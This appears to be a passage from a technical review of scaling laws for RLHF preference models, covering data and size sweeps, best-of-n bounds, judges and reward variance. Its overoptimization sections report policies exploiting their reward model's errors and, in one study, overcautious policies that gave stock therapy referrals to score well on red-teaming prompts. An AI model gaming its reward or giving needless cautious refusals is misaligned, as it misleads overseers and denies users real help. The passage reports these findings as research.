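Liu and colleagues trained models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the 26 million curated pairs. The 1.7B model averaged 75.2 across seven tests, while the best earlier 70B model averaged 73.8, so better data more than made up for a fortyfold difference in size.

Size still mattered when the data stayed the same, but not in a regular way:

| Starting model | Increase in size | Gain in average score | Gain per doubling |
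|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 1.7B | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B to 4B | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 | 4B to 8B | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 | 1B to 3B | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 | 3B to 8B | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Neither family follows a log-linear trend. With identical training data, the gain per doubling shrinks in the Qwen family and grows in the Llama family. At 8 billion parameters, the Llama model is 6.5 points ahead of the Qwen model, so the initial training of the language model can matter as much as several doublings in size. The Llama models come from slightly different releases, which may explain part of the jump.

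In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained preference models to recognize correct programs, using automated tests to supply the labels. On RM-Bench, which covers chat, math, code and safety, their models scored 78.8, 82.9 and 84.1 at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The gain per doubling fell from 3.3 points to 1.2. This result does not independently confirm the Qwen pattern, because the 8B model started from the Skywork model of that size. When the same three models picked the best of eight programs, the average scores were 38.2, 39.8 and 44.2, so the gain per doubling rose instead, from 1.3 points to 4.4.

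### Power laws for loss

The cleanest power law comes from a task without human labels. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes POLAR, which trains a model to tell language models apart. The model sees a prompt and two responses, and learns to give a higher score when both responses come from the same language model than when they come from different ones. Training data are practically unlimited because any collection of language models can produce them. POLAR later uses a smaller set of human rankings to adapt the model to people's preferences.

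With five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters, Dou and colleagues fitted

loss = 0.9 × *N*^(−0.0425)

where *N* is the number of parameters. A second fit gives loss as 2.4 × *C*^(−0.0342), where *C* is the computing power used in training. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 2.9%, and doubling the computing power lowers it by 2.3%. The fits explain about 99% of the variation in loss (R² of 0.989 and 0.991).

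Such a close fit is weaker evidence for a power law than it appears, because the fitted loss falls only from 0.424 to 0.373 over this range. At the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 220 million parameters, the power law gives 0.3976 and a straight line between the two ends gives 0.3984, a difference too small to detect with five models. Most preference model sweeps have the same problem, because a power law with a small exponent is nearly identical to a log-linear trend until the input has grown by a factor of thousands. The two differ mainly in long extrapolations, where there is little evidence for either.

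Lower loss on this task also didn't always lead to better predictions of human preferences. After adaptation to human rankings, POLAR models with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters performed about equally well on tests of human preference, although the larger one was more useful for training policies.

### Where the sweeps agree

Other groups have replicated the finding of diminishing returns. When the test resembles the training data, more comparisons and larger models usually improve accuracy, but each additional comparison or parameter adds less than the one before. This is true even of the Llama models in the Skywork sweep. Their gain per doubling in size grew, but their gain per additional billion parameters fell from 2.4 points to 1.7.

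The slope differed between sweeps. Doubling the number of comparisons added from about 1 to nearly 5 points in the older sweeps, and nothing in Skywork's uncurated data. Not every test produced a straight line, or even a rising one.

A team can't take its slope from another group's paper, but it can easily measure its own. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a preference dataset report how much more accurate a model is when trained on the full set than on 10–25% of it. A team can make the same check partway through collecting labels, before paying for the rest. The test comparisons should come from the people whose preferences the model will predict, and should use the kinds of response it will judge.

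## Whether higher accuracy produces better assistants

Askell and colleagues expected policies to improve roughly in step with preference models, because how well a policy produces good responses should depend closely on how well the preference model recognizes them.

A simple case shows why higher accuracy could produce better assistants. Suppose true quality and the preference model's score are jointly normal across a policy's responses, with correlation ρ. The preference model then ranks a random pair correctly with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, and best-of-*n* sampling improves quality by ρ times as much as it would with a perfect preference model.

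| Accuracy | Correlation | Quality gained from best-of-16 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.77 |

Accuracy here means agreement with true quality rather than with noisy labels. Near 72%, one extra point of accuracy raises quality by about 0.04 standard deviations. Anthropic's formula predicts a gain of roughly one point from doubling the number of comparisons, so even in this favorable case users would hardly notice the difference.

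This case also leaves out overoptimization, since true quality keeps rising as *n* grows.

### Anthropic's tests

If a preference model is well calibrated and training raises a policy's score by 1 point, people should prefer the new responses about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues trusted this prediction only within the range of scores they had checked. When they tested only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They suggested this was because good responses are harder to tell apart and were rare in the training data. Two high-scoring responses also tend to have similar scores, which would lower accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated model.

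Researchers tested for overoptimization by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate preference model on each half. They then trained a policy with one model and scored its responses with both. The scores were similar until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. The policy had probably begun to exploit errors specific to that model. Larger preference models were more robust, and policies trained with small ones eventually received low scores from the 52-billion-parameter model.

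This test can't detect errors that both models share. If crowdworkers in both halves of the data liked broken web links, for example, both models would learn to reward them.

Crowdworkers also compared policies from different points in training. The policies improved significantly, but by less than the preference model predicted. Much of the shortfall arose because the policy, during training, added one response to a conversation that other models had written, whereas crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies they were comparing.

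Some earlier policies had failed more visibly by recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had overoptimized these policies for harmlessness, since a cautious stock reply was enough to score well on red-teaming prompts.

Another experiment compared two helpfulness datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only base comparisons, and the other was an even mix of base, rejection sampling and online comparisons. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mix. Anthropic's preference model was less accurate on the newer rejection sampling and online comparisons, so a dataset isn't less useful for training just because a preference model is less accurate on it.

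### Measuring overoptimization with a gold model

Finding the point at which true quality starts to fall takes repeated human evaluation, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI replaced human judges with a gold model, a preference model with 6 billion parameters whose scores counted as true quality. They used its labels to train smaller preference models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized policies against each one. As optimization continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

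They fitted one formula for each method, with *d* as the square root of the KL divergence:

gain from best-of-*n* = *d*(α − β*d*)

gain from reinforcement learning = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The coefficient α mainly describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the preference model's errors reduce the gain. In an invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-*n* peaks at 1.25, when *d* = 2.5 and the KL divergence is 6.25. Reaching this peak takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. The gain would return to zero at a KL divergence of 25, but getting there would take about 200 billion responses per prompt.

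Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own training runs and explained the square root. For a small change in the policy, the score rises in proportion to the change, but the KL divergence rises with the square of the change, so the score is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the preference model's parameter count, and that larger preference models allowed higher gold scores. More comparisons also improved gold scores, but the coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, preference models of every size did little better than chance.

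### How reward gain grows with comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to the question of data with newer models. They trained preference models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each of 128 new prompts, a 4-billion-parameter policy generated 8,192 responses. The researchers then found the value of *n* at which best-of-*n* gained the most gold reward. This peak gain grew roughly as the square root of the log of the number of comparisons.

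They derived this form from a simplified model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. The argument has three steps:

1. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so the expected quality of the others is just the average.
2. A policy therefore can't do better, on average, than choosing the best of those 2*M* responses.
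3. The chance that one response is more than *t* standard deviations above average falls roughly as exp(−*t*²/2). Among 2*M* responses, the best is typically where 2*M* × exp(−*t*²/2) is about 1, so *t* is about √(2 log 2*M*).

A similar argument limits the gain from a policy whose KL divergence is at most *K*. Together, the two limits give

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

where *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a case in which the gain grows at this rate, so the limit has the right form. It implies that developers should let the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller limit wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

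If *p* is 1, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons, 4.5 for 10,000 and 4.9 for 100,000. Each tenfold increase in comparisons adds a little less than the one before, so the limit grows slightly more slowly than log-linearly.

The experiments can barely distinguish these two forms. For the 0.6B preference model, the square root of log *M* fitted peak gain with an R² of 0.992, and plain log *M* with 0.990. With random errors in the labels, plain log *M* fitted slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951. With error-free labels, the square-root form fitted the two larger models better, and the difference was statistically significant. But if the two curves meet at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by only about 4% of the total rise. The results are much stronger evidence against growth in proportion to *M* or to its square root, which had R² of 0.571 and 0.803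 at 0.6B.

The derivation also doesn't fully explain the experiment. In the simplified model, labels carry no information about responses outside the dataset, yet the experiment's preference models improved results on entirely new prompts. They must have learned something general about quality, which the theory represents only crudely through *p*. The researchers also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve therefore measures the benefit of more varied prompts as well as more labels.

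The result concerns reward gain, not accuracy, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's log-linear formula. Aouad and colleagues used only best-of-*n* and reweighting of responses that the policy had already generated. They did not test human preferences or train a policy with reinforcement learning.

### Larger preference models in policy training

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, did train policies, using preference models with 9 and 32 billion parameters. Both learned from the same mixture of chat preferences and correctness labels for math and code. The 9B policy averaged 50.7 on five tests of reasoning and knowledge before reinforcement learning. These are its averages afterward, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm:

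| Responses per prompt in training | 9B preference model | 32B preference model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

A preference model more than three times as large added about a point or less. It helped more when Hou and colleagues used it for best-of-*n*, so their reinforcement learning did not capture the full benefit. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the smaller preference model produced the better policy. They suggested that the larger one may have overfitted noise in the human preferences.

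Data variety had a clearer effect. In a separate math experiment, preference models were trained on up to 11,000 questions with up to 40 solutions each. For the same total number of solutions, covering more questions gave better best-of-*n* results than collecting more solutions per question.

Larger policies gained less from the same preference model. With the 32B preference model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for a 9B policy to 1.9 for a 200B policy. Part of the drop may be because larger policies usually start with higher scores and have less room to improve.

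A more recent paper, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), found a larger benefit from size, using judges instead of preference models that score each response separately. A judge, or generative reward model, is a language model that reads two responses and writes which is better. The researchers trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare short stories. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The labels came from a 32-billion-parameter "gold" judge that the researchers had trained on Reddit votes, and it matched 79% of held-out votes.

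During policy training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt and the judge picked one. Training then made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The gold judge compared stories from different policies, and the researchers converted its choices to Elo ratings. They averaged the five highest ratings from each training run.

Larger judges clearly improved a 4B policy, even when they were larger than the policy. With answer-only judges of 4B, 8B and 14B, the policy's ratings were 1467, 1513 and 1630. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8B judge led to a slightly higher rating (1488) than the 14B judge (1437).

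Raychev and colleagues summarized the results with the formula

Elo = *a* + *b* log(policy size) + *c* log(judge size)

with separate values of *a*, *b* and *c* for answer-only and reasoning judges. Doubling the judge's size added 136 Elo points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. A policy with a 136-point advantage would win about 69% of comparisons. Doubling the policy's size added 176 and 119 points.

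The formula explains 95% of the variation, but it has six coefficients fitted to only 16 configurations. For each kind of judge, the researchers tried five judge sizes with a 4B policy and three other policy sizes with a 4B judge. They never combined, for example, a 14B judge with an 8B policy, so the data can't be used to tell whether large policies need larger judges. They also trained each configuration only once.

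The gain per doubling looks far larger than in Hou and colleagues' study, but the two studies measured different things. The smaller judges were trained on the gold judge's labels, so the test measured exactly the preferences they had learned. Hou and colleagues used outside tests, where a preference model can help only if its preferences match what the test measures.

### When the more accurate model trains a worse policy

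The story experiments are also direct evidence against choosing a judge by accuracy alone. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges did at every size, yet the answer-only judges led to better policies in seven of eight matched settings. Their average advantage across all eight was 107 Elo points.

Large differences in judge accuracy were still informative. Training a 4B reasoning judge raised its accuracy from about 60% to 83%, and the best rating of the policies trained with it rose from 542 to 803. Small differences were less informative. In another experiment, a partly trained judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

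The advantage of answer-only judges may partly reflect the choice of gold judge, which also gave answers without reasoning and could share their biases. Raychev and colleagues checked some of the results with a different judge, a 235B model. It preferred the stories from answer-only training in 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to half to settle the question. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

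High ratings from the gold judge did not guarantee good writing either. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line. The gold judge compares two stories at a time, so it can't penalize a policy for repeating itself across prompts.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identified another reason why accuracy can mislead. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if it scores above the policy's average for that prompt, and the further above average it scores, the larger the change. If a preference model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses a policy is likely to write, the policy learns slowly, even if the ranking is perfect. Razin and colleagues measured the spread of these scores as reward variance and proved a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound is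 inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times longer.

They tested the idea with a 2.8B policy and a gold model. Five preference models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. A sixth had the gold model's exact ranking but compressed scores. Because multiplying every score by a constant also changes the variance, they first put all the models on a common scale. The table shows four of the six:

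| Preference model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

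The negative correlations don't show that accuracy is harmful. They come from only six models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but slow, and they note that the relationship can change with the set of models. Accuracy also becomes more important as training continues, because policies trained with less accurate models stop improving sooner and can get worse. For best-of-*n*, only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate preference model is always the best choice.

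This distinction may help explain why studies of benchmarks disagree. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top preference models and the quality of the policies trained with them. But *RM-Bench* (2024) found that preference models with higher benchmark scores picked better answers to math and coding problems in best-of-*n* sampling. Those problems also have correct answers, so a benchmark and a downstream test are less likely to reward different things. WorldPM's best-of-*n* results on general chat were much less consistent.

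*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark designed to predict downstream results better. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so that its results don't depend on prompts from the tests used to evaluate policies. For most prompts, the preference model must pick the one correct response out of four, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

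One part of the benchmark also measures score gaps, using questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good preference model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the differences among the correct answers. Otherwise, reinforcement learning could push a policy toward always answering "red".

Malik and colleagues found that scores on the new benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-*n* results and also helped predict PPO results. However, a policy could turn out much worse if its preference model came from a different family of language models than the policy, even if that preference model had a high benchmark score. Razin and colleagues found that the best of four public preference models depended on the policy being trained. A developer planning to use reinforcement learning should therefore try the leading preference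 models in short training runs with the actual policy, and have people compare the results.
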